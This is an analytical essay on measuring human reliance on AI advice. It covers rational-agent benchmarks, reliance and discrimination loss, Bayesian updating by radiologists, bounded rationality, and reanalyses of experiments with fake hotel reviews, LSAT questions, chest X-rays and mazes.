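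The split between the losses is not a reliable guide to what would help. The random reader has no reliance loss, yet if she can't learn to recognise artefacts, the best thing she can do is follow the AI every time. That would take her from 86 to 90 and recover two-thirds of her shortfall. The appropriate level of 80% is for an agent that picks the right 24 scans, and someone who picks them at random has a different best level. Reliance loss is defined as the smallest loss that anyone with a given reliance level could have, and the rest is counted as discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a measure meant to reduce one of the losses will probably affect the other.

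### Fake hotel reviews again

Lai and Tan concluded that people made better decisions, and trusted the AI more, as they received more information from it. They measured trust by how often people accepted its verdicts. Guo and colleagues compared the results of the five groups that saw the AI's verdict against the baseline and the benchmark.

Every group performed worse than the baseline, which in this experiment means always following the AI. The benchmark was only slightly higher than the baseline. Even an ideal decision-maker could gain little from consulting people who were right about half the time, so Guo and colleagues consider the experiment poorly suited to studying complementary performance. An experimenter could have worked this out before testing any explanations, using the accuracy of the AI and of unaided people.

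The mis-reliant benchmark also fell below the baseline, so participants would have done worse than the AI alone even if they had followed it equally often but in the best possible cases. This means they followed it too rarely, because anyone who follows the AI too often but chooses the cases perfectly does at least as well as the AI, as does a reader who accepts everything. Although participants accepted 74% of the wrong verdicts, on the whole they underrelied on the AI.

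The two groups that did best were people who saw a heat map and people who read that the AI was about 87% accurate. Their reliance losses were similar, but the second group had a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise when relying on the AI was the better choice.

That explanation needs more evidence. The accuracy figure was the same for every review, so it could help only indirectly, for instance by giving people something to compare their own confidence with. Lai and Tan also told some groups, falsely, that the AI was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Even people who read 50% followed the AI's advice more than people who saw no figure, which suggests that many were responding to the presence of a number more than to its meaning. The two groups that Guo and colleagues compare also differed in accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points.

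The comparison of reliance losses is uncertain too. Guo and colleagues write that the losses differed between the types of explanation, but they call the differences not significant in a note on their published chart. They chart both losses without stating the values, but the accuracy figures set a minimum for the two combined. The benchmark can't be below 87%, so even the best group was at least 12.4 percentage points short of it.

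### Questions from a law school test

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiments so that the AI would not be far better than the people. In one experiment, participants answered 20 logical reasoning questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each question had four possible answers. The AI was right on 65% of them, and people in a pilot study were right on 67%.

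The study had five groups of about 100 people each. One group worked without the AI. The other four saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and three of those groups also saw explanations, which one of the researchers had written with the help of a test-preparation book. One kind of explanation gave an argument for the AI's answer. Another also gave an argument for the AI's second choice. A third, called adaptive, included the second argument only when the AI's confidence was lower.

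People who saw the recommendation and the confidence score got 20.1% more answers right than those who worked alone, and every group with AI help did better than both the AI alone and unaided people. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. An argument for the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues took this as a sign that explanations make people accept the AI's answer whether or not it is correct.

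The reanalysis by Guo and colleagues confirms that people in every group followed the AI too often. The mis-reliant benchmark was close to the full benchmark, so a decision-maker who followed the AI just as often, but in the best cases, would have lost almost nothing. Participants scored well below both benchmarks. Most of their loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either that loss or the loss from following it too often.

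A warning about the AI's accuracy might be enough if people simply trust the AI too much, but if they follow it on the wrong questions, a general warning may only make them reject good and bad advice alike. Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that show where the AI tends to succeed or fail, rather than how it reached its answer. A designer would still need to know what people get wrong, because discrimination loss does not distinguish between people who misjudge the AI's chances of answering a question correctly and people who misjudge their own.

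The discrimination loss also depends on how good the rational agent is assumed to be. For their main results, Guo and colleagues let the agent memorise the recorded outcomes, so some choices that turned out badly by chance may be counted as poor discrimination. When they grouped similar cases instead, as in the X-ray study, discrimination loss was again the larger part of the loss.

### What a choice between two recommendations leaves out

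Calculating a reliance level requires knowing what the person would have answered alone. In the published version of their paper, Guo and colleagues assume that people make their own prediction before they see the AI's. A later version assumes only that people have some inner model that would let them make one. This is more realistic, but the formula still requires the person's own answer.

In the two experiments above, participants who received advice never gave a first answer, so Guo and colleagues draw one from the distribution of human answers to the same review or question. This can make people look more reliant than they were. If unaided people are evenly split on a review, a participant who ignores the AI will still match its answer half the time. When the answer drawn for her differs from the AI's, she will appear to have followed its advice half the time, so her reliance level on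 such reviews comes out at 50% instead of zero. This makes the finding that people relied on the AI too often in the LSAT experiment less secure.

Experimenters can ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, but doing so may change how people use the advice. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested. Some participants made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's prediction from the start. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. A hospital that shows staff the AI's answer immediately therefore can't assume that they rely on it in the same way as people in an experiment who answer first.

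The reliance level also leaves out every case in which the person and the AI agree. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from such cases, but much can still go wrong in them. On 5 of the 8 scans that the rational agent gets wrong, the specialist and the AI made the same mistake. An AI that confirms her first impression may also discourage her from taking a second look, which would not change her reliance level.

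A good explanation could even help her correct such shared mistakes. Suppose that on 4 of the 5 scans, a heat map draws her attention to a shadow that she had overlooked and the AI had misread, and she corrects her answer. If she also follows the best policy on the other scans, she gets 96 right. The benchmark is still 92, because the rational agent may only choose between her first answer and the AI's. Her discrimination loss is therefore negative, at (92 − 96)/2 = −2. The benchmark is an upper limit only for people who choose between those two answers on every scan, although Guo and colleagues describe it as a limit on what anyone can achieve.

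The same can happen when a person and an AI disagree. If a student thinks the answer to an LSAT question is C, and the AI's argument for B makes her realise that it is D, the advice has helped her even though she rejected it. This would count in her reliance level as not following the AI, and the benchmark would allow only for B or C. People may usually settle on a third answer when they estimate numbers. Someone who values a house at $300,000 and sees an AI's estimate of $340,000 may well settle on $320,000. Guo and colleagues call this a limitation and leave the extension to continuous answers for future work.

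None of this counts against the general form of the rational benchmark, in which the agent can also give a third answer. Researchers can use that form to evaluate the decisions themselves, but they then lose the neat division into reliance and discrimination, because a student who answers D has followed neither recommendation.

The payoff function needs care as well. In the reanalyses of the hotel reviews and the LSAT questions, a correct answer earns a point and effort costs nothing. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) presents a model in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem herself, at a cost in effort of $\lambda$. If a right answer is worth $\nu$ and a wrong one costs $\beta$, she does best to accept whenever

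$$P_{AI} > P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\nu + \beta}$$

where $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ are the probabilities that the AI and she would be right. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs nothing, and solving the problem takes effort worth 0.1 points. With a 70% chance of being right herself and a 65% chance for the AI, she can expect 0.60 points from solving it and 0.65 from accepting. She would count as overreliant if an experimenter scored only her accuracy, although by her own payoffs she made the better choice.

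## The objection that people are not Bayesian

Reliance loss and discrimination loss both measure how far a person falls short of an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An obvious complaint is that no such person exists. Written out as an argument, it runs:

1. People do not update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
2. It makes no sense to judge people by a standard that they do not meet.
3. So researchers should not use the rational benchmark to judge explanations or people's reliance on AI.

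The first premise is close to the truth, although AI-assisted decisions provide less direct evidence for it than one might expect. The second premise confuses two uses of a standard. A different objection based on the same facts about people is more serious.

### Do people update by Bayes' rule?

A well-known departure from Bayes' rule is base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Suppose that 1% of women who attend breast-cancer screening have cancer, and that the test detects 80% of cancers and comes back negative for 90% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 healthy women. A woman who tests positive therefore has only about a 7% chance of having cancer. When asked for this probability, some physicians give the test's 80% detection rate instead.

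*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, which uses this example, reports an experiment on whether AI advice makes the neglect worse. Forty-six people in the UK, most with little medical knowledge, used ten unspecific symptoms to judge whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare, with six locally acquired cases in Europe. Each participant judged 120 patients, first alone and then with an AI's diagnosis. For half of the patients, the diagnosis came from a model trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases. For the other half, it came from a model whose training data were about 90% dengue, a flaw called class imbalance. The researchers chose the cases so that each model was right half the time.

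The odds that they estimated imply the following numbers of dengue diagnoses for every 100 diagnoses of a cold:

| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's advice | 63 | 70 |
| After the AI's advice | 50 | 110 |

As the trials went on, people using the unbalanced model also gave dengue more often as their first answer, before they saw the model's advice. The model's pattern seems to have influenced their own judgment.

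The researchers conclude that the AI's bias amplified base-rate neglect. They counted people as neglecting base rates if they diagnosed the diseases about equally often, so they took the low rate of dengue diagnoses before the AI's advice as a sign that people had considered the disease's rarity. Bayes' rule is a much stricter test, under which anyone who believed the instructions should hardly ever have diagnosed dengue from symptoms that fit a cold just as well. But the patients came from an artificial data set in which the three diseases were equally common, so participants who ignored the instructions had the more accurate prior. The study shows that a biased AI can shift people's answers, but not how far those answers were from Bayes' rule, because it never compares them with a Bayesian answer, which would depend on which of the two priors was used.

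The same problem affects the results on reliance. When people's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer in 55% of cases with the balanced model and 12% with the unbalanced one. The researchers suggest that people noticed the systematic error and lost confidence in the AI. But people who had just read in the instructions that dengue is almost absent from Europe had a good reason to reject an AI that kept diagnosing it, so some of this apparent underreliance may be Bayesian reasoning from that prior.

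An experiment with professionals provides better evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Sometimes they also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, sometimes the patient's clinical history, and sometimes both. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on about 224,000 X-rays, and it used only the image. For each condition, the radiologists gave a probability on a slider and said whether the patient needed follow-up. Some could win a $120 bonus under a scoring rule that rewarded honest probabilities.

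To measure how someone updates, a researcher needs to know that person's belief about the same patient with and without the AI. One group, at a hospital chain in Vietnam, read each of 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the earlier ones. Another group read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. A third group never saw the same patient twice, so its results help to estimate the AI's average effect but can't be used to measure how an individual updates.

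The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though they moved their probabilities towards the AI's. Seeing the predictions made them more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Clinical history did help, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

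The fact that the AI's predictions sometimes did harm is the clearest sign of a departure from the ideal. A Bayesian with correct beliefs can always disregard a useless signal, so on average an extra one cannot make her decisions worse. Agarwal and colleagues describe the departure with an equation for the odds $O$ that a radiologist gives to disease after seeing the AI's prediction:

$$\log O = b\,\log L_{AI} + d\,\log O_H$$

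Here $O_H$ is the odds that her own information supports. $L_{AI}$ is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the disease is present than if it is absent. For a Bayesian, $b$ and $d$ are both 1, and she calculates $L_{AI}$ given what she already knows. The researchers look for two kinds of error. In *automation neglect*, $b$ is smaller than $d$, so she gives the AI too little weight relative to her own information. In *signal dependence neglect*, she treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence even though she and the AI used the same image.

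Some invented numbers show how the two errors combine. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 20%, and a certain shadow is four times as likely in people who have it as in people who don't. A radiologist who sees the shadow should raise her estimate to 50%. The AI then flags the patient only because of the same shadow. This adds no information, so she should stay at 50%. If she treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 80%. If she also gives the AI only half the proper weight ($b = 0.5$), she multiplies the odds by only two and reaches 67%.

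The model that best fits the radiologists' answers includes both automation neglect and double counting. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that automation neglect alone would still leave the AI's predictions helpful, since beliefs would move in the right direction but not far enough. Double counting can make the predictions harmful. In the invented example, a manager who noticed only that the radiologist gave the AI too little weight and told her to trust it more would push her estimate from 67% towards 80%.

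The errors are serious enough to change who should read the scans. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most patients should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone. If radiologists combined the two sources correctly, a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction would be the best choice for many more patients.

The departure is hard to measure exactly. Nobody knows for certain which patients had which conditions, so the researchers counted a condition as present if five chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50%. They also had to estimate the correct Bayesian answer with a machine-learning model. The conclusions held when they defined the right answer in other ways.

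Even so, the radiologists may have been Bayesians with a mistaken picture of the AI. A radiologist who thinks the AI relies on different parts of the image than she does will treat its prediction as independent of her own, and she could update flawlessly from that belief. Agarwal and colleagues leave this possibility open. They had told participants that the AI used only the X-ray and had shown them 50 examples of its output, but that may not have been enough for participants to learn how its errors overlapped with their own. So the experiment establishes that radiologists fell short of a well-informed Bayesian, but the first premise, taken literally, is a more specific claim about how they reason.

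### Judging by a standard that nobody meets

Jessica Hullman answered the second premise in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (October 2025). She argued that critics who point out that people are not rational mistake a normative theory for a descriptive one. If people always made the best choice, there would be nothing to measure. The Carnot limit, the highest efficiency a heat engine could reach in theory, is a similar standard in physics. No real engine reaches it, but engineers use it to see how much an engine could improve.

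Hullman adds that anyone who evaluates decisions relies on some standard, and that people who reject decision theory often leave theirs unstated. In research on AI advice, the usual alternative is outcome grading, which is stricter: even the rational agent fails it on three of the scans. If a standard should be rejected because people do not meet it, outcome grading should be rejected before decision theory.

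The second premise is more plausible if "judge" means "blame", but a researcher can measure a shortfall without blaming anyone for it. It would be unreasonable for a hospital to discipline radiologists for failing to work out in their heads how much their evidence overlaps with an AI's, and standards that account for the effort of thinking are meant to be fairer.

To be useful, the measurement should also point to the cause. Hullman, Kale and Hartline divide the shortfall into four losses, according to the step at which the person departs from the rational agent. Each can occur in the scan example, where the AI is right in 83% of its disagreements with the reader, but in only a third of those with a visible artefact:

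| Loss | What goes wrong | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | She starts from the wrong probability | She thinks the AI is right in only 10% of disagreements, so she always keeps her own answer | 70 |
| Receiver | She does not take in the signal | She never looks for artefacts, so she always follows the AI | 90 |
| Updating | She draws the wrong conclusion from the signal | She sees the artefact but lowers the AI's chances only to 60%, so she still follows it | 90 |
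| Optimisation | She picks an action that does not fit her belief | She correctly puts the AI's chances at one in three, but accepts its answer because the software has already filled it in | 90 |

The last three readers have the same accuracy and the same reliance level of 100%, but each needs a different remedy. One needs something to draw her attention to the artefact, one needs to learn what an artefact implies, and one needs software that doesn't fill in the answer.

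A researcher can tell the three readers apart by asking how likely the AI is to be right on a scan with an artefact. They will answer 83%, 60% and 33%. Someone who started at 94% and updated correctly would also answer 60%, so the researcher has to ask for the starting estimate too. Errors in belief also do not always change decisions. A reader who updates correctly will make the same decisions as the rational agent if she starts anywhere between about 18% and 91%.

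Separating the losses also requires knowing the payoffs. Agarwal and colleagues asked radiologists for both a probability and a recommendation, and used the two answers to estimate how much radiologists mind a missed disease compared with a false alarm. This approach treats a radiologist who recommends follow-up at a probability of 10% as cautious, but she might equally be bad at acting on her beliefs. Her answers alone cannot distinguish the two, so they are not enough to measure optimisation loss.

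In her reply, Hullman describes decision theory as a logic of consistency, but the benchmark requires more than that. The reader who thinks the AI is right in 10% of disagreements updates perfectly from that belief and acts on the result, as a Bayesian should. She still loses 22 scans relative to the rational agent, who also knows how accurate the AI really is. If an experiment withholds that information from the reader, her loss may be due to the experimenter.

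### Why an ideal agent cannot rank explanations

A critic can strengthen the objection by accepting the benchmark and asking what a perfect agent can show about help meant for imperfect people. Guo, Ustun and Hullman themselves provide the main step of this argument, a proposition about the value of an explanation to an agent that already has all the information used to produce it.

Let $x$ be the features of the case, $\hat{y}$ the AI's prediction and $z$ the explanation. Software computes $z$ from $x$ and $\hat{y}$, so the same case and prediction always produce the same explanation, whatever the true state $s$ is. The probability of that explanation is therefore 1, with or without knowledge of the state, and Bayes' rule gives

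$$p(s \mid x,\hat{y},z) = \frac{p(z \mid x,\hat{y},s)\;p(s \mid x,\hat{y})}{p(z \mid x,\hat{y})} = \frac{1 \times p(s \mid x,\hat{y})}{1} = p(s \mid x,\hat{y})$$

The explanation leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged, so it also leaves its action and its expected payoff unchanged:

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce signal A from signal B without knowing the state, B is worth at least as much as A in every decision problem. Anyone with the case and the prediction can compute the explanation, and anyone with all three can discard the explanation, so the case and prediction are worth the same with or without it. By similar reasoning, the prediction adds no value for an agent that has all the AI's inputs, so a perfect Bayesian looking at the scan would need neither the AI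 nor its heat map.

The proposition has limits. If the AI uses a blood test that the physician cannot see, an explanation that mentions the result may give even a perfect Bayesian new information. The rational agent also knows from the start how features relate to outcomes, so an explanation that shows a similar past case and its outcome adds nothing to that knowledge, but it may teach a real physician something about the disease.

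Within those limits, an explanation can help people only because they depart from the ideal. Guo and colleagues state that giving people explanations assumes irrationality. Without human error, there would be no point in evaluating these explanations, so the original objection is wrong to treat that error as a reason to give up the benchmark.

But the proposition also creates a problem for the standard, because a faithful heat map, a misleading one and a blank page are all worth the same to the ideal agent. The theoretical value, $R_X - R_\varnothing$, is also the same for all three, as it depends only on the decision problem. Guo and colleagues call this "a feature, not a bug", since it makes researchers check whether a decision leaves room for improvement before they test anything. That check is sensible, but a designer choosing between two explanations needs to know which will help more.

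Guo and colleagues offer a partial solution. They split the theoretical value into what an agent could gain from the explanation alone and what it could gain only by going back to the case:

$$R_X - R_\varnothing = (R_Z - R_\varnothing) + (R_X - R_Z)$$

The first part does differ between explanations, because some contain more of the answer than others. Guo and colleagues warn that the explanation with the most information may not be the most effective. Suppose a program prints "the AI often misreads scans with streaks" beside every scan. Because the sentence is always the same, on its own it gives no information about any particular scan, and the first part is zero. Yet it could raise the specialist who copies the AI from 90 correct answers to 92. Guo and colleagues use this kind of case against Fok and Weld, who hold that a person and an AI can do better together than either alone only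 if the explanation lets the person verify the AI's answer.

In one of their own demonstrations, the value of an explanation to an ideal agent differed from how much it helped the judge. The task was to judge whether a language model had learned from toxic comments. Each explanation listed between one and five features of the model's internal activity, which a tool called a sparse autoencoder had extracted and another language model had described in words. For the ideal agent, the value of the list rose up to three features and then levelled off. The judge in the experiment gained nothing from one or two features and 2 percentage points from three, then kept improving, with gains of 3 points from four and 4 from five. The judge was a language model standing in for a person and the gains were small, so this illustrates the problem without showing how common it is among people.

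### Random highlights and fake reviews

The hotel-review experiment provides evidence from real people. Compared with people who saw no explanation, Guo and colleagues estimate the following gains in accuracy:

| Explanation | Gain in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map over the words | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Similar reviews as examples | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Heat map over random words | 7 | 3 to 10 |

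Judging by the accuracy figures that Lai and Tan reported, the "no explanation" group must have seen the AI's verdict as well as the review. People who saw the verdict and a heat map scored 10.6 points higher than people who saw only the verdict and 21.4 points higher than people who saw only the review. A gain of 10 points fits the first comparison, and so do the figures for examples. These gains therefore come from adding an explanation to the AI's advice.

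The ideal agent would have gained nothing from any of the three explanations once it had the review and the verdict. On their own, the real heat maps and the examples held 40–50% of the theoretical value, and about 26–39% of the value that people's own decisions lacked. Guo and colleagues therefore find it unsurprising that these explanations helped. They think such explanations have more potential as a way to get people to extract more from the text.

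The random highlights achieved about 70% of the gain from the real ones, which suggests a simpler mechanism. Lai and Tan report that people followed the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones. The AI was right on 87% of the reviews, so people who followed it at those rates, equally often whether it was right or wrong, would have been right 67.3% and 71.2% of the time. That difference of about 4 points is larger than the real highlights' actual advantage of about 3, so greater acceptance of the advice is enough to explain the whole advantage.

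Lai and Tan draw a more favourable conclusion. They take the higher rate of following as a sign that people got valuable information from the real highlights, beyond a placebo effect. But if the highlights had helped people to judge the advice, the difference between how often they followed right and wrong verdicts should have grown. That difference was statistically significant with random highlights and not with real ones. (This doesn't prove that random highlights were better, since the two groups may not differ significantly from each other.)

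Other groups in the experiment saw explanations without the AI's verdict, and they were only slightly more accurate than people who saw only the review. Lai and Tan suspect that even this small gain depended on the three training reviews that participants saw at the start. One participant noticed many highlighted uses of "my" and "I" in the fake training review and looked for the same pattern afterwards. If explanations had mainly helped people read the reviews better, they should have improved accuracy more even without a verdict.

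Getting people to follow a much better judge is a real benefit in terms of expected payoff, and random highlights should be credited when they produce it. The benchmark shows how much there is to gain, but it doesn't show that highlighting words will make people more compliant. Establishing that requires a descriptive theory of how people respond to explanations, or an experiment.

Guo and colleagues sketch the beginnings of such a theory with three kinds of imperfect agent. A misinformed agent sees the case unclearly, and an explanation helps if it is easier to read than the case itself. A misoptimising agent has the right beliefs but acts on them erratically, and an explanation helps if it lets the agent judge when to accept the AI's answer. An uninformed agent doesn't know how features, predictions and outcomes are related, so it cannot assess an explanation and benefits only from being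 told something directly, such as the probability that the AI is right. These three agents correspond roughly to receiver, optimisation and prior loss, but none of them explains why random highlights work.

Given this objection, designers can still use the benchmark to set an upper limit on the possible gain and to locate the loss, but to rank explanations they also need evidence about the people who will use them.

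### People who reject the axioms on reflection

Everything so far assumes that people make a mistake when they choose differently from the rational agent. Two famous examples challenge that assumption. Both concern the axioms, the basic principles of consistent choice from which theorists derive the rule of maximising expected payoff.

The French economist Maurice Allais published the first in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a payoff of zero, the first preference requires

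$$u(1) > 0.89\,u(1) + 0.10\,u(5), \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5)$$

and the second requires the reverse. No payoff function fits both.

In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, as if fewer than 30 balls were black. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if more than 30 were black. They prefer known odds, and no single set of probabilities can represent both choices.

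Hullman mentions both paradoxes among the familiar evidence that people violate the axioms, and answers that the theory is normative. This answer works for people who agree that they made a mistake once they are shown the conflict. But some people stand by their choices even after seeing it, and they are disputing the norm itself.

Defenders of the axioms have several replies. The statistician Leonard Savage, who set out the standard version of the theory, at first made the same choices as Allais's subjects. He then pictured the gambles as 100 numbered lottery tickets and saw that, in each pair, 89 of them paid the same whichever gamble he took. He decided that only the other 11 should matter, and changed his mind. Defenders also reply that the theory can accommodate the choices if the payoffs include regret, since winning nothing feels worse after turning down a guaranteed million, but this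 makes the theory harder to refute. They also point out that people who break the axioms can refuse free information that would help them decide.

For most experiments on AI advice, the dispute matters little. Each correct answer earns a point, and participants are judged on their total over many cases. It follows arithmetically that nobody can beat the benchmark on average, whether or not they accept the axioms. The dispute matters more when a choice is rare and serious, or when nobody knows how reliable the AI is. Suppose a radiologist is right 70% of the time, and her hospital has just installed an AI whose accuracy there could be anywhere from 55% to 95%, with 75% as the best estimate. If she sticks to her own answers because she knows her own odds, the standard counts this as underreliance. Someone who sides with Ellsberg's subjects would call it a reasonable preference, and no measurement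 of her accuracy could show that this view is wrong.

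## Standards for people with limited time and attention

The rational agent works out the best action instantly and without effort. A radiologist with a full list of patients can't do that. She could catch more of the AI's errors if she measured every shadow again or called a colleague, but each check takes time that she needs for the next scan. Some critics therefore argue that the right standard has to account for the time and effort that thinking takes. By that standard, someone who skips a check that isn't worth the time and effort has chosen well, even if she misses an error as a result.

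Theorists of rational choice have long known about the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Bounded Rationality* quotes a 1967 draft by Leonard Savage, in which a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if that costs more than she could win. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking, but suspected that this would lead to paradox. Part of the difficulty is that deciding how much to think about a decision also takes thought.

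### Satisficing, simple rules and limited computation

Herbert Simon, who coined the term "bounded rationality", proposed in 1955 to replace "the global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that suits the information and computing power people actually have. In chess, one of his examples, a player would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe to calculate a perfect game, yet people play quite well. Simon's alternative to maximising was *satisficing*, which means considering options one at a time and taking the first that reaches a level set in advance, called the aspiration level.

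Suppose the specialist in the scan example wants to be at least 90% sure of every answer. When she and the AI disagree and there is no artefact, she accepts the AI's answer, which has a 96% chance of being right. When there is an artefact, she looks further, because her own answer has only a two-in-three chance of being right. The rule is easy to follow, and she doesn't have to decide how much her time is worth. But satisficing alone gives no reason to choose 90% rather than 60%, a threshold at which she would never look further.

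*Ecological rationality* concerns the fit between a simple rule and the environment in which people use it. A bird that picks insects off leaves does well where most insects sit on plants, but badly where most are flying. Simple rules can also be surprisingly accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a formula by the psychologist Robyn Dawes that predicted marital happiness from how often a couple had sex minus how often they argued. Only two of thirty happy couples argued more often than they had sex, while all twelve unhappy couples did. Researchers have since found that counting the cues for and against a prediction often beats a fitted statistical model when data are scarce. Beating such a model doesn't mean beating the rational benchmark, because the model has to estimate probabilities that the rational agent knows.

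"Follow the AI unless there is an artefact" is a rule of this kind. It gets 92 of the 100 scans right, as many as the rational agent, and people can use it without calculating probabilities. But it works well only while the AI is weak on scans with artefacts. If an update made the AI right on 5 of the 6 disputed artefact scans instead of 2, the rule would get 89 scans right, while always following the AI would get 93.

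The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out *resource rationality* in a 2020 paper, which Levy (2023) discusses in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* On this view, people should make the best use of the limited time and computation they have. If $m$ is a method of deciding, such as accepting the AI's answer or checking it first, the best method is the one that maximises

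$$\mathbb{E}[u(a,s) \mid m] - \text{cost}(m)$$

The three standards can lead to different judgments of the same conduct. Suppose the hospital doubles the specialist's workload and she keeps to her 90% rule. She is still satisficing, and her rule fits the scans as well as before. But an hour of her time is now worth more, so by resource rationality she may be checking too much.

### When it pays to check the AI's advice

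Resource rationality is the easiest of the three to turn into a calculation. Suppose that a correct decision is worth $12 more than a wrong one, and that a check always reveals the truth. Let $q$ be the probability that the answer the specialist would otherwise give is wrong. A check that costs $c$ is worth making when

$$c < 12q$$

Suppose first that the artefacts don't show up on her screen, so all 30 disagreements look alike to her. The AI is wrong in 5 of them, so $q$ is one in six, and checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than $2 a case. At a cost of $3, her best choice is to accept the AI's answer every time, which earns her 25 × $12 = $300. Checking every case would earn her 30 × $12 − 30 × $3 = $270. Under outcome grading, the five errors she accepts would count as overreliance, even though she made the best choice available.

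If she can see the artefacts, the value of a check depends on the scan:

| Scans | Number | Chance that her best unchecked answer is wrong | Most that a check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree, artefact visible | 6 | 1 in 3 | $4.00 |
| They disagree, no artefact | 24 | 1 in 24 | $0.50 |
| The two agree | 70 | 1 in 14 | $0.86 |

At $3 she should now check the 6 artefact scans and no others. She gets 94 scans right, 2 more than the rational agent that could not check. So she should still check some scans despite the cost, and the cost determines which ones.

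Once "check first" is on the list of actions and the payoff function includes the time and attention it takes, the situation is an ordinary decision problem and needs no new theory of rationality. Savage's difficulty remains because someone still has to do the calculations, but that person need not be the radiologist. A hospital can work out once which scans should get a second look and give its staff a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a comparison with arithmetic, whose axioms determine which answers are correct, though nobody would use them to teach children to add. Similarly, the benchmark can determine how good a decision was without being advice on how to make it.

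The calculation also helps with a problem from the previous section, where an ideal agent with the scan and the prediction gained nothing from any explanation and so could not rank explanations. If examining a scan takes effort, an explanation that reduces the effort can be valuable even to someone who reasons perfectly. For the specialist who cannot see artefacts, an explanation that lowers the cost of a check from $3 to $1 makes it worth checking all 30 disagreements, and she earns $330 instead of $300. An explanation that lowers the cost only to $2.50 makes checking easier but is worth nothing, because she still does best to accept every answer.

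### The maze experiments

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that many earlier experiments had found no benefit from explanations because checking an explanation took as much effort as doing the task. Reading an argument about an exam question, for example, may take as much effort as answering the question. They predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to check.

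Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to find the one that could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. They ran five studies with 731 people, some of whom supplied data for more than one:

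| Study | What varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size of the maze; highlighted path or none | 340 | Highlights reduced overreliance in hard mazes, with no clear effect in easy or medium ones |
| 2 | Highlighted path or written directions | 340 | Less overreliance with highlights |
| 3 | How obvious the explanation made an error | 286 | No overreliance with the most obvious version |
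| 4 | Pay of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | Less overreliance at 50 cents |
| 5 | How much pay people would give up for an explanation | 76 | More for highlights than for written directions, and more in medium than in easy mazes |

Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. People who saw no explanation accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones, as the cost account predicts. The researchers also expected the highlighted path to help in medium mazes. The estimated effect was in that direction but was too uncertain to support the prediction.

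The researchers had predicted that highlights would have no effect in easy mazes, and they treat that prediction as confirmed. But the interval around the estimate for easy mazes was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one they found in hard mazes. So although highlights clearly helped in hard mazes, the study doesn't establish that they helped more there than in easy ones.

The second study better supports the view that reliance depends on effort, because both kinds of explanation had the same content. Written directions ("left, left, up, right") describe the same path as a highlighted line, but following them square by square is tedious. In both medium and hard mazes, people who got the directions accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the line, and did no better than people who got no explanation.

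In the third study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. But the group had only 15 people, who each saw three wrong suggestions, and the blue line appeared only when the AI was wrong, so it practically marked the suggestion as wrong. Software that can tell where a path crosses a wall could also reject the path without asking anyone.

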